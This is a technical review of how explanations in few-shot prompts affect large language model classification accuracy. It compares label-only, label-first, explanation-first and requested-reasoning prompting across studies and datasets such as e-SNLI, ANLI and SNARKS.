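# In-context classification with explained examples: what explanations in the prompt change in large language models

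## Examples with labels only and examples with explanations

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A person can often give it a task without changing its weights by writing a prompt with a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one, because the model continues the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. The solved cases, called examples here and "demonstrations" in much of the literature, are inputs shown with their correct labels. In classification, the answer has to come from a short fixed list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

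Since about 2022, people have also explained in each example why its label is right. This often raises accuracy, but sometimes it has no effect or lowers it. The source of a gain is hard to identify, because it could be the explanation's content, its form, the input words it emphasizes, or the reasoning it leads the model to write before answering.

### One item, two prompts

Most of the relevant experiments use natural language inference. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). The prompt below has one example and one test input, both from a set of pairs that *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used in its prompts.

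```
Choose entailment, contradiction or neutral.

Premise: A kid doing a trick on a skateboard.
Hypothesis to label: The kid eating lunch inside the cafeteria.
Answer: contradiction

Premise: A boy peers out of an open window.
Hypothesis to label: The boy looks out the window.
Answer:
```

This is label-only prompting. Whatever the model puts after the last "Answer:" is its prediction, and the right one is "entailment". The explained prompt has one more line per item:

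```
Choose entailment, contradiction or neutral.

Premise: A kid doing a trick on a skateboard.
Hypothesis to label: The kid eating lunch inside the cafeteria.
Explanation: The kid cannot do a trick and eat lunch at once.
Answer: contradiction

Premise: A boy peers out of an open window.
Hypothesis to label: The boy looks out the window.
Explanation:
```

With the second prompt, the model writes a sentence or two about the boy and the window before it gives a label. That text is the model's reasoning (also "chain of thought"), while the explanation is the text already in the prompt. Compared with the first prompt, the model therefore reads more about the skateboard pair and also writes something about the window pair. In a third arrangement, zero-shot reasoning, the model is asked to reason without seeing any explained example.

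Explanations can come from human annotators, as for the skateboard pair (slightly reworded here), from another model, or from the model doing the classifying. He and colleagues put explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo into prompts for Mistral and Llama 2, and in one comparison they had Vicuna write its own.

### From prompt to label

Call the test input x and the labelled examples E. Label-only prompting picks the label with the highest probability given both:

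ŷ = the y that maximises p(y | x, E)

When a model's probabilities are available, they can be used to choose a label without generating any text. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, did this with five small open models and a prompt much like the first one above. For each allowed label, they added up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and took the label with the highest total. They also divided by the total over all labels, which turns the scores into probabilities but cannot change which label is chosen. On MNLI, a large inference dataset with three equally common labels, accuracy at each model's best setting ranged from 50% for Llama 3.2 3B to 81% for Gemma 2 9B. Phi-4-mini gave nearly every input the same label with up to five examples, then matched Gemma with fifteen. The accuracy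 of a label-only baseline can therefore vary a lot.

With explained examples, call them E′, there are two steps. The model first produces a reasoning text r, then a label that depends on it:

r is drawn from p(r | x, E′)

ŷ = the y that maximises p(y | x, r, E′)

Strictly, this is a shortcut. The probability of a label given the prompt is a sum over every text the model could have written on the way to it:

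p(y | x, E′) = Σ_r p(r | x, E′) · p(y | x, r, E′)

In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) write the rule with the sum but call the sum impractical. Phi-4-mini, for example, has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10¹⁰⁶ possible strings of twenty tokens. Ye and colleagues instead use one text in place of all of them, which they generate by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. Other researchers draw the text at random.

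The most likely text a model could write may not end in the most probable label. Suppose the model would write one of three texts about the boy, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The most likely text ends in "neutral" and the other two end in "entailment". A model that writes only its most likely text answers "neutral", although "entailment" has a total probability of 0.60.

The practical remedy is to sample many reasoning texts and take the most frequent answer. An answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability over all possible reasoning texts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that sampling 40 texts per question raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on grade-school arithmetic problems from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. In arithmetic, a slip in one line makes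 the answer wrong, and there is no reason to expect the same gain in classification. The method also requires generating 40 times as much text. Still, an experiment with one reasoning text per input gives noisier results than the prompt could deliver with voting.

### What label-only examples teach

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether examples teach a model which inputs go with which labels, as training data teach an ordinary classifier. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the label set, so the skateboard pair might have come with "entailment". On up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with six models, the largest being GPT-3, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification.

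Labels that are right by chance do not explain the result, although a random label is right about one time in three in natural language inference. When every label was wrong, a model already trained on many tasks in this format kept 92% of the gain from examples in classification. GPT-J, which had no such training, lost nearly ten points.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores dropped by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Giving only inputs or only labels worked about as well as giving no examples. They concluded that examples mostly supply a format, a set of possible labels and a sense of what the inputs look like, and that the model already has the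 rest of what it needs.

That 2022 conclusion turned out to be too strong. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on newer models and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Wherever normal examples beat guessing, random labels almost always made the probabilities worse, and for the largest model, Llama 2 70B, they did so on all nine datasets. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop was so small because accuracy is a coarse measure, the prompts had only 16 examples, only one of the models had more than 20 billion parameters, and the models may have been close to guessing on some tasks.

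They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to label private messages between two of the researchers by who had written each one. Llama 2 models did clearly better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. It is hard to see how the models could have done this without learning the mapping from the examples.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two abilities their current names, task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and then applying the prior, the label the model would favour from its training alone. A model that does only this would give the same answer if the labels were shuffled among the examples. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the input–label pairs, so shuffling the labels would hurt performance.

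Pan and colleagues used three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets to separate recognizing a task from learning the mapping between inputs and labels. Correct labels allow both abilities, while random labels allow only recognition. In the third kind, arbitrary symbols replace the label words (for example, 0 and 1 for the sentiments, reassigned for every prompt) and there are no instructions, so the model can answer only by learning the mapping. With random labels, models of 350 million parameters scored above chance, but scores hardly improved with model size or more examples, whereas scores with symbols improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well on symbols as on ordinary labels.

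The symbol curve was flatter for natural language inference, and Pan and colleagues think models rely more on their priors in that task. Many experiments on explanations use the same task. If a few labels alone teach a model little about what counts as entailment, an explanation has more room to help, at least in models of that generation.

Later work has mostly kept the distinction between task recognition and task learning. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that the ability to learn labels like "foo" and "bar", or to follow deliberately flipped labels, comes mainly with scale. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger. Yang, Cho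 and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. In their account, recognition heads move the model's internal state towards the candidate labels as a group, and learning heads then turn it towards the correct one.

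Two results from 2026 suggest that labels have an even stronger effect than Min and colleagues thought. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples that all carried the same wrong label, such as "cat" before a question about a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. When the labels were nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on "dog". The labels in the prompt seem to work as a list of permitted answers. This is compatible with the random-label result, since random labels still show the whole list. The largest of Liu's models had 8 billion parameters, and whether much larger models behave this way is an open question.

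In the other result, from *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) classified political texts with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, using the labelled texts most similar to each input as examples. They then changed the labels on those examples. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, this lowered Mistral's score against the true labels from 0.77 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt still contained the correct written definitions. This drop is far larger than the 2.6 points Min and colleagues found, probably in part because they drew their examples at random, and random examples have little bearing on any particular test input.

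When the retrieved examples closely resemble the input, the model may do little more than copy their labels. Mishra and colleagues classified inputs by a vote among the retrieved examples' labels, without a language model. On two of their three tasks, the vote recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples had given Mistral. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, found a similar result on news topics, where voting got 88% right and GPT-4o-mini got 89% with the same ten examples. On film reviews, voting got 72% and GPT-4o-mini got 92%. The examples were less relevant there, and Narnoli and Surdeanu suspect that the model relied on what it had learned in training.

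### Datasets that recur

The experiments on explanations return to a handful of datasets:

- SNLI has about 570,000 premise–hypothesis pairs, which grew out of image captions and carry labels from human annotators.
- e-SNLI is SNLI with a human-written explanation for every label, and it is the usual source of explained examples.
- HANS has pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words or phrases of the premise, so a model that takes overlap for entailment goes wrong: "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer".
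- ANLI consists of inference items that people wrote to fool existing models, in three rounds, each aimed at models that had trained on the rounds before.
- PAWS tests paraphrase and not inference: its sentence pairs share nearly all their words, often in a different order, and may or may not mean the same.
- ECQA has multiple-choice questions about common sense, with human explanations of the answers.
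- SNARKS, from the BIG-bench collection of tasks, shows two nearly identical sentences and asks which one is sarcastic.

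## Reading explanations and writing reasoning: where the gain arises

Explained prompting changes two things at once, what the model reads and what it writes before its label, and either could be responsible if accuracy goes up. Researchers can tell them apart only by varying them separately, which gives four conditions:

| | Model gives its label at once | Model writes reasoning, then its label |
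|---|---|---|
| Examples with labels only | label-only prompting | requested reasoning |
| Examples with explanations | label-first prompting | explanation-first prompting |

Requested reasoning is the label-only prompt plus an instruction to think before answering. Zero-shot reasoning uses the same kind of instruction but no examples, so it is not in the table, although some researchers use it as a substitute. Explanation-first prompting is the explained prompt from the previous section.

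Label-first prompting needs a small trick. A model produces text from left to right, so nothing it writes after a label can change that label. If the explanation in each example stands below the label, the model reads the explanations and still answers at once:

```
Choose entailment, contradiction or neutral.

Premise: A kid doing a trick on a skateboard.
Hypothesis to label: The kid eating lunch inside the cafeteria.
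Answer: contradiction
Explanation: The kid cannot do a trick and eat lunch at once.

Premise: A boy peers out of an open window.
Hypothesis to label: The boy looks out the window.
Answer:
```

After giving its answer, a model usually imitates the example and adds a line of explanation. That line justifies a label already given and is not reasoning. *Explanation-Aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-Context Learning* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) credits the practice of putting the label before the explanation to Lampinen and colleagues, who proposed it in *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?* (2022).

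Write A(e, r) for accuracy, where e is 1 if the examples carry explanations and r is 1 if the model reasons before its label. The whole gain from explanation-first prompting then splits into two parts:

A(1,1) − A(0,0) = [A(0,1) − A(0,0)] + [A(1,1) − A(0,1)]

The first bracket is the gain from writing reasoning when the prompt has no explanations to imitate. The second is the gain from adding explanations for a model that would reason anyway. The total gain can also be split using the label-first condition, as [A(1,0) − A(0,0)] + [A(1,1) − A(1,0)]. The two splits can differ, because explanations may matter more to a model that is about to write something similar. Most researchers have run two or three of the four conditions. Those who run only label-only and explanation-first prompting can measure the left-hand side of the equation but cannot divide it.

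### Explanations before and after the label

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested every condition except requested reasoning, on four models that were large for their time. OPT and GPT-3 were trained only to predict text, while InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 were also trained on instructions and human annotations. One of the three tasks was classification, on e-SNLI, with 32 examples in the prompt. The other two were question answering over a supplied text. In SYNTH, the text lists invented facts (Danielle is a student, Mary hangs out with Danielle) and the question is who hangs out with a student. In ADVHOTPOT, the answer requires facts from two paragraphs, and the text also includes two misleading paragraphs.

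Each task had 250 test items. Ye and Durrett ran each experiment with three random sets of examples, or five for InstructGPT, and always took the model's most probable output. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for label-only, label-first and explanation-first prompting, in that order.

| Model | e-SNLI | SYNTH | ADVHOTPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 44.0 / 43.4 / 39.3 | 40.5 / 40.2 / 29.6 | 49.7 / 43.3 / 52.6 |
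| GPT-3 | 43.3 / 48.7 / 40.4 | 49.5 / 51.3 / 47.1 | 49.1 / 48.7 / 54.1 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 / 59.4 / 41.8 | 54.8 / 53.6 / 58.5 | 53.2 / 51.5 / 58.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 / 69.4 / 75.6 | 72.0 / 81.1 / 86.9 | 77.7 / 77.2 / 82.4 |

On e-SNLI, three of the four models (OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT) did worse when they had to write an explanation before answering. InstructGPT's accuracy fell by 15 points to 41.8%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Reading the explanations did these models little or no harm, since their label-first accuracy was between 0.6 points below and 5.4 points above their label-only accuracy. So for these three models, the loss in natural language inference came from writing explanations.

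With text-davinci-002 it was the other way round. On e-SNLI, reading the explanations added 0.3 points and writing them added another 6.2. On SYNTH, reading added 9 points and writing 6 more. The e-SNLI result is shaky because the 75.6% accuracy with written explanations has a standard deviation of 7.6 points across only three sets of examples. Ye and Durrett declined to say why this model differed from InstructGPT, since OpenAI had not described in enough detail how it trained either model.

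Yu and colleagues ran the same three conditions on more classification-like data: e-SNLI, the three rounds of ANLI, and the question-answering sets ECQA, OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. They also tried the majority vote from the previous section, with nine sampled reasoning texts per input. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent. PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-L are smaller and larger versions of the same Google model.

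| Model | Label-only | Label-first | Explanation-first, one text | Explanation-first, vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 60.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| PaLM 2-L | 79.1 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.3 | 47.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 |

Label-first prompting beat label-only prompting in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. This is the clearest evidence that a model can gain from explanations it only reads. The measured gain may be an underestimate. Yu and colleagues put as many of 48 examples into each prompt as would fit, and explanations take up room, so the explained prompts may have held fewer examples.

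Having the models write one reasoning text before the label then removed part of the gain, or nearly all of it for PaLM 2-L. On e-SNLI, PaLM 2-L scored 87.4% with labels only, 88.8% with label-first prompting and 84.6% with explanation-first prompting. StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of inference, was the only dataset on which PaLM 2-L did better with explanation-first prompting (85.5% against 83.2%). Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, did better with explanation-first prompting on five of the seven datasets, so the results do not follow a simple pattern by model size either.

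The same comparison on recent models gives smaller differences. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, had models decide whether a text shows a particular psychological trait. One task was to find gratitude in Reddit posts. The other two used therapeutic writing by young women with a mental health diagnosis. One was to find "positive meaning making", where the writer reports some good that came out of a bad experience, and the other was to find "negative core beliefs", which are sweeping negative judgments about oneself, other people or the world. Each task had about 800 human-labeled texts, split into three parts.

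For each task, Anglin and colleagues assembled 50 prompts from different wordings of the definition, instructions and coding rules, and kept the best and the worst. They then searched for a good set of four to ten examples and tried explanations written by humans and by gpt-5.4, placed before and after the labels. They switched off gpt-5.4's built-in reasoning. The table shows the results with the best prompt for each task. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct.

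| Task | Model | Label-only | Label-first | Explanation-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | gpt-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gratitude | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Meaning making | gpt-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Meaning making | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Negative core beliefs | gpt-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Negative core beliefs | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

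Label-first prompting matched or beat explanation-first prompting in every comparison here, but by at most 0.03, and the standard errors are 0.02 to 0.05. Anglin and colleagues say they have too little data to detect small effects. Only one row shows a gain from explanations, gpt-5.4 on negative core beliefs, and only 65 of the texts behind that row contain such a belief. The winning prompt had an F1 of 0.85 on fresh texts, but they did not run the label-only prompt on the same texts, so it is unknown how much of the advantage was luck.

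Results varied more with the worst prompts. On negative core beliefs, gpt-5.4 with a poor description of the task scored 0.81 with label-only examples, 0.56 with explanations after the labels and 0.45 with explanations before them. Llama 3.3 with its own worst prompt scored 0.69 with label-only examples, 0.62 with explanations after the labels and 0.76 with explanations before them. It is hard to see a pattern in these scores, but the choice of prompt had a larger effect than explanations did. The best prompt beat the worst by 0.17 on average before any examples were added, while adding explanations to a good prompt with good examples changed the average by about zero.

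### False reasoning and labels that do not follow

A model that reasons before giving a label can also reason falsely or give a label that does not follow from its reasoning. Ye and Durrett counted both kinds of error. They could check SYNTH automatically, because a correct explanation there consists of two sentences copied from the supplied facts. For the other two datasets, they read InstructGPT's output by hand.

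With explanation-first prompting on SYNTH, 27% of InstructGPT's reasoning texts contained a false statement about the input, and 35% did not support the answer that followed. text-davinci-002 did better, at 8% and 15%. On ADVHOTPOT, InstructGPT's figures were 20% and 9%. For one ADVHOTPOT question about which of two men was older, InstructGPT correctly wrote that one was born in 1835 and the other in 1808, but then answered with the man born in 1835.

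Label-first prompting changes the kinds of errors that occur. On SYNTH, InstructGPT's justifications were consistent with its answer 95% of the time but false 48% of the time. This makes sense if the model generates whatever would support the answer it has already given. On e-SNLI, 99% of the justifications were consistent with the label. Ye and Durrett did not assess whether these were true, because they often rely on common knowledge that the premise does not contain.

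A false justification can still be useful as a warning that the answer may be wrong. In the label-first SYNTH runs with InstructGPT, the truth of the justification matched the correctness of the answer in 90% of cases. Ye and Durrett therefore chose the most probable of the model's top five answers that had a true justification, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Natural language inference has no list of facts to check against, so they used a rough substitute, the share of the justification's words that also occur in the premise:

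v = |words in the justification that occur in the premise| / |words in the justification|

They then corrected the model's label probabilities p with a small linear model, whose weights W and b they fitted on up to 96 extra labelled pairs:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here [p; v] is the list of label probabilities with v added at the end, and softmax turns the resulting scores back into probabilities. With all 96 extra pairs, the correction raised the accuracy of label-first prompting on e-SNLI from 59.4% to 68.5%. The same correction without v reached 65.4%, or 63.9% when applied to label-only prompting. The overlap score therefore added about 3 points, and the other 6 came from fixing the model's skewed preferences among the three labels.

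Yu and colleagues looked at the other failure, labels that do not follow from the reasoning. When they sampled reasoning texts and labels at random, PaLM 2-S gave a label on e-SNLI that was not its own most probable one, given the reasoning it had just written, in 14.6% of cases. This is an artefact of sampling. It can be removed by going back to the sum over reasoning texts in the previous section and estimating it from the N sampled texts r₁ … r_N, using the probability of each label after each text:

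ŷ = the y that maximises Σⱼ p(y | x, rⱼ, E′)

Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.55 after each of nine reasoning texts. Summing these probabilities always gives "entailment", while a majority vote among nine labels drawn with them gives it only about 62% of the time.

On e-SNLI, PaLM 2-S scored 68.7% with an unweighted vote over nine reasoning texts, compared with 71.0% for label-first prompting. Taking the most probable label after each text and then voting gave 73.2%, and adding up the probabilities gave 73.8%. At least on this dataset, some of what the model seemed to lose by writing its reasoning first was noise in how the experimenters read off its answer. Yu and colleagues also weighted each text by the model's own estimate of its usefulness, which raised accuracy to 75.0%. Ye and Durrett's word overlap did not work as a weight here. Without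 the probability sum, it gave 67.7%, slightly less than the unweighted vote, while the model's own estimate gave 69.8%.

### Explained prompting against two baselines

The broadest recent comparison covers a wide range of tasks and explanations but leaves out label-first prompting and requested reasoning. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets: ECQA, e-SNLI, SNARKS, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), Boolean Expressions and Causal Judgment. In Boolean Expressions, the model decides whether a string such as "not (True) and (True)" is true. In Causal Judgment, it reads a short story and predicts how a typical person would answer a question about what caused what.

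Each prompt with examples contained six, all items that the model had got wrong without examples. The idea is that a model learns more from corrected mistakes than from easy cases, and Dhaini and colleagues report that examples the model had got right worked less well. The explanations came from four sources: humans (for ECQA and e-SNLI only), GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, and the tested model itself. All the models saw the correct label before explaining an item. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini wrote a short explanation for every item, while the tested model explained the items in three steps.

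The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and five runs. The last four columns are for explained prompts, which differ in who wrote the explanations.

| Dataset (items) | No examples | Zero-shot reasoning | Label-only | Own | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (310) | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI (168) | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
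| SNARKS (181) | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean Expressions (250) | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal Judgment (190) | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K (250) | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

The best explained prompt beats label-only prompting by 23 points on SNARKS and 25 on Boolean Expressions, but zero-shot reasoning, which uses no examples or explanations, achieves most of the gain on SNARKS and more than half of it on Boolean Expressions. Compared with the stronger baseline for each task, the best explained prompt is ahead by 0.8 points on ECQA, 0.2 on e-SNLI, 6.2 on SNARKS, 11.0 on Boolean Expressions and 0.6 on Causal Judgment. On GSM8K it is 4.1 points behind. These margins slightly overstate the benefit of explanations, because each uses the best of three or four explanation sources, chosen after the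 results were known.

Of the two datasets most like ordinary classification, e-SNLI benefits from labelled examples and SNARKS mainly from reasoning. On e-SNLI, six labelled pairs raise accuracy by 13 points, while zero-shot reasoning leaves it unchanged. Adding explanations to the labelled pairs raises accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than the effect of a single test pair, which is about 0.6 points. On SNARKS, six labelled pairs of sentences add only 2 points, but asking the model to reason adds nearly 19. A model may know what sarcasm is and still need to write out a comparison of two nearly identical sentences.

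The e-SNLI average also hides large differences between models that cancel out. With human explanations, Llama 3.3 70B went from 73.5% to 80.7% and Mistral 7B from 67.9% to 60.9%, while the other two models moved by less than 2 points. Mistral's accuracy fell with all four sources of explanations. The baseline also depends on which six examples the prompt contains. When Dhaini and colleagues used two other sets, picked for the measured faithfulness of the models' own explanations, label-only accuracy on e-SNLI was 73.7% with one and 74.9% with the other. Human explanations for the same examples raised the first to 76.2% and lowered the second to 74.1%. On Boolean Expressions, switching to these sets raised label-only accuracy from 67.1% to 73.2% and 78.6%.

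The advantage over zero-shot reasoning belongs mostly to the weaker models. These are the per-model results on the two datasets where it is largest, with explanations by o3-mini:

| Dataset | Model | Label-only | Zero-shot reasoning | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNARKS | GPT-4o-mini | 60.9 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| SNARKS | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| SNARKS | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 70.9 | 76.6 |
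| SNARKS | Mistral 7B | 46.4 | 58.5 | 74.6 |
| Boolean Expressions | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Boolean Expressions | Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Boolean Expressions | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 82.6 | 90.5 |
| Boolean Expressions | Mistral 7B | 59.0 | 44.9 | 80.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with no examples than with six explained ones. Mistral 7B gained 16 points on SNARKS and 35 on Boolean Expressions from explained examples. On Boolean Expressions, simply asking it to reason had made it worse than label-only prompting, so the explained examples probably showed it how to work through an expression. Dhaini and colleagues similarly interpret the pattern as outside support that makes up for what a small model lacks.

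Two details of the set-up make some of the columns hard to interpret. For the models' own explanations, the prompt template tells the model to give its answer first and the steps afterwards, but the examples in the same template put the explanation first. A model that followed the instruction was in effect using label-first prompting. This could be why the models' own explanations had no effect on SNARKS, though it fits less well with the gains on Boolean Expressions. The second detail is the label-only figure for GSM8K. Six questions with answers raised Llama 3.1 8B from 16.0% to 82.5%, a very large gain for a model that is supposed to write only a number. The answers stored in GSM8K include worked solutions, so perhaps the examples contained them, or the models wrote out their working unasked. In either case, that baseline would not be label-only in the sense used for the other datasets.

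The larger gap is the lack of a prompt with labelled examples and a request to reason but no explanations, which is needed to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the examples. Zero-shot reasoning lacks both, so when an explained prompt beats it, the extra points may come from the explanations or simply from the six labelled inputs. On e-SNLI, where labels alone add 13 points, the comparison with zero-shot reasoning is close to useless for judging explanations.

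### Labelled examples and a request to reason

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, ran that condition as a side experiment, with GPT-4o on the three rounds of ANLI. Each prompt had eight examples from the training data of the first round. For the explained prompts, GPT-4o had written the explanations, following the recipe of He and colleagues. For requested reasoning, they kept the labels, left out the explanations and ended the prompt with the words "Let's think step by step", plus a note on how to format the answer. They repeated everything with four random draws of examples and test items. Accuracy, in percent:

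| Prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 70.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Requested reasoning | 74.9 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Explanation-first | 75.6 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 68.2 |

GPT-4o's accuracy is 64.4 with neither explanations in the prompt nor written reasoning (A(0,0)), 68.8 with written reasoning alone (A(0,1)), and 68.2 with both (A(1,1)). Writing the reasoning adds 4.4 points and reading the explanations subtracts 0.6, so explained prompting gains 3.8 points overall. The explanations did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy. Honda and Oka similarly conclude that one line of reasoning per example gives a model this strong little that it does not already have.

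Explained examples raise accuracy by 3 to 5 points in every round, but the middle row of the table shows that a single sentence at the end of the prompt raises it as much. An experimenter who reported only the first and last rows, as is common, might well conclude that the model had learned from the explanations what counts as entailment.

The standard deviation of requested reasoning in round 1 was 4.4 points, so the experiment could not rule out a benefit of a point or two from the explanations. GPT-4o also read explanations it had written itself, which are unlikely to contain much that it could not have produced on the test input. Human explanations of a specialised labelling scheme might help more, though the results of Anglin and colleagues on psychological texts are not encouraging. Without a label-first condition, it is also unclear whether reading the explanations would have helped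 GPT-4o if it could not write out its reasoning before the label.

Model strength probably matters most. In the experiments of Dhaini and colleagues, explained prompts did much better than bare reasoning for Mistral 7B but no better for Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o belongs with the stronger models. If explanations help mainly by getting a model to write something sensible before it answers, they should matter less as models become able to do this on request. The PaLM 2 results are similar for reading alone, where the gain from label-first prompting was 7 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger.

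Even for GPT-4o, though, explained examples worked better than a request in one case. Honda and Oka changed the final instruction to ask for reasons why each possible label could be correct. GPT-4o often ignored this and wrote the usual general steps, and its accuracy stayed at 74.4%, 65.6% and 65.7% in the three rounds. When the examples themselves contained a reason for every label, as Honda and Oka propose, it scored 77.4%, 67.6% and 67.7%.

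## How the explanations are produced and chosen

Building an explained prompt involves writing the explanations and choosing the examples. Both steps affect accuracy, and many experimenters change them together, so a gain that seems to come from a good explanation may come from a well-chosen example.

### Human writing

An annotator reads an input with its correct label and writes why the label is right. In e-SNLI, the explanation is usually one short sentence. In the samples that Dhaini et al. used, e-SNLI explanations average 11 words and ECQA explanations average 44. Writing explanations is slow and expensive, and annotators' judgments are inconsistent. Few datasets have human explanations. He et al. had to write 32 explanations themselves to also test pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether both questions mean the same thing.

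Annotators also take shortcuts. The human explanation for the boy at the window, the test input in the first section, is the premise, the word "so" and the hypothesis. In another e-SNLI pair, the premise is that a man jumps off his skateboard on top of a cement ramp, and the hypothesis is that a man jumps off a skateboard at the top of a ramp. The pair is labeled "neutral", which looks like a mistake because the premise seems to entail the hypothesis. The annotator justified the label on the grounds that someone jumping off a skateboard need not be on a ramp, which is true, but the man in the premise is on top of one. He and colleagues use both explanations as samples for a model to imitate.

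### Asking a model to explain a known label

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write most of the explanations. The generation prompt contained an instruction to give a short and precise reason for a label, one explained example for each label (three for natural language inference, two for the Quora questions), and a new input with its correct label. The model then wrote an explanation, and the new input, its explanation and its label became one example in the prompt for the model under test. Each test prompt held eight examples, and every experiment was repeated with four sets of examples, so each task needed only 32 explanations. That required one model call per explanation and two or three sentences written by people for the whole task.

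Accuracy depends on which model writes the explanations. On ten inference test sets, Vicuna 30B averaged 60.3% with its own explanations, 62.1% with Llama 2's and 63.5% with GPT-3.5-turbo's, compared with about 56.5% with human-written ones. A more expensive generator is not always better, though. Dhaini and colleagues found that o3-mini did no better overall than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

Nearly all of these procedures give the generator the correct label. Without it, the generator sometimes explains a wrong answer, and the model then learns the mistake from the prompt. Auto-CoT, an earlier method, has this problem because it groups similar inputs, asks the model to think step by step about one input from each group, and puts whatever answer the model reaches into the prompt.

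Dhaini and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an explanation supports the correct label. Their examples were all questions the tested model had previously got wrong, so its explanations of its own answers defended mistakes. Having the model write a new explanation for the correct label raised accuracy by 4.7 points on average over five datasets. The effect varied widely, with changes of 17.7 points on Boolean Expressions, 6.7 on e-SNLI, 2.9 on Causal Judgment, −0.1 on SNARKS and −3.5 on ECQA. Without Boolean Expressions, the average gain would be 1.5 points. An explanation of a wrong truth value must contain a wrong calculation, while an argument for the wrong answer to a common-sense question may still contain many sensible remarks.

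The drawback is that the generator starts from the answer, so it only has to make the label plausible. That is easier than finding the label, and the text may leave out the step that leads to it. The pattern "premise, so hypothesis" fits any pair of sentences and doesn't help a model decide whether the hypothesis follows. At test time there is no label to start from, and a model that imitates the pattern has in effect chosen its label by the time it writes "so".

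An experimenter could instead have a model reason without seeing the label and keep only the explanations that reach the correct label. This would tend to remove the hard items, where an explanation might be most useful.

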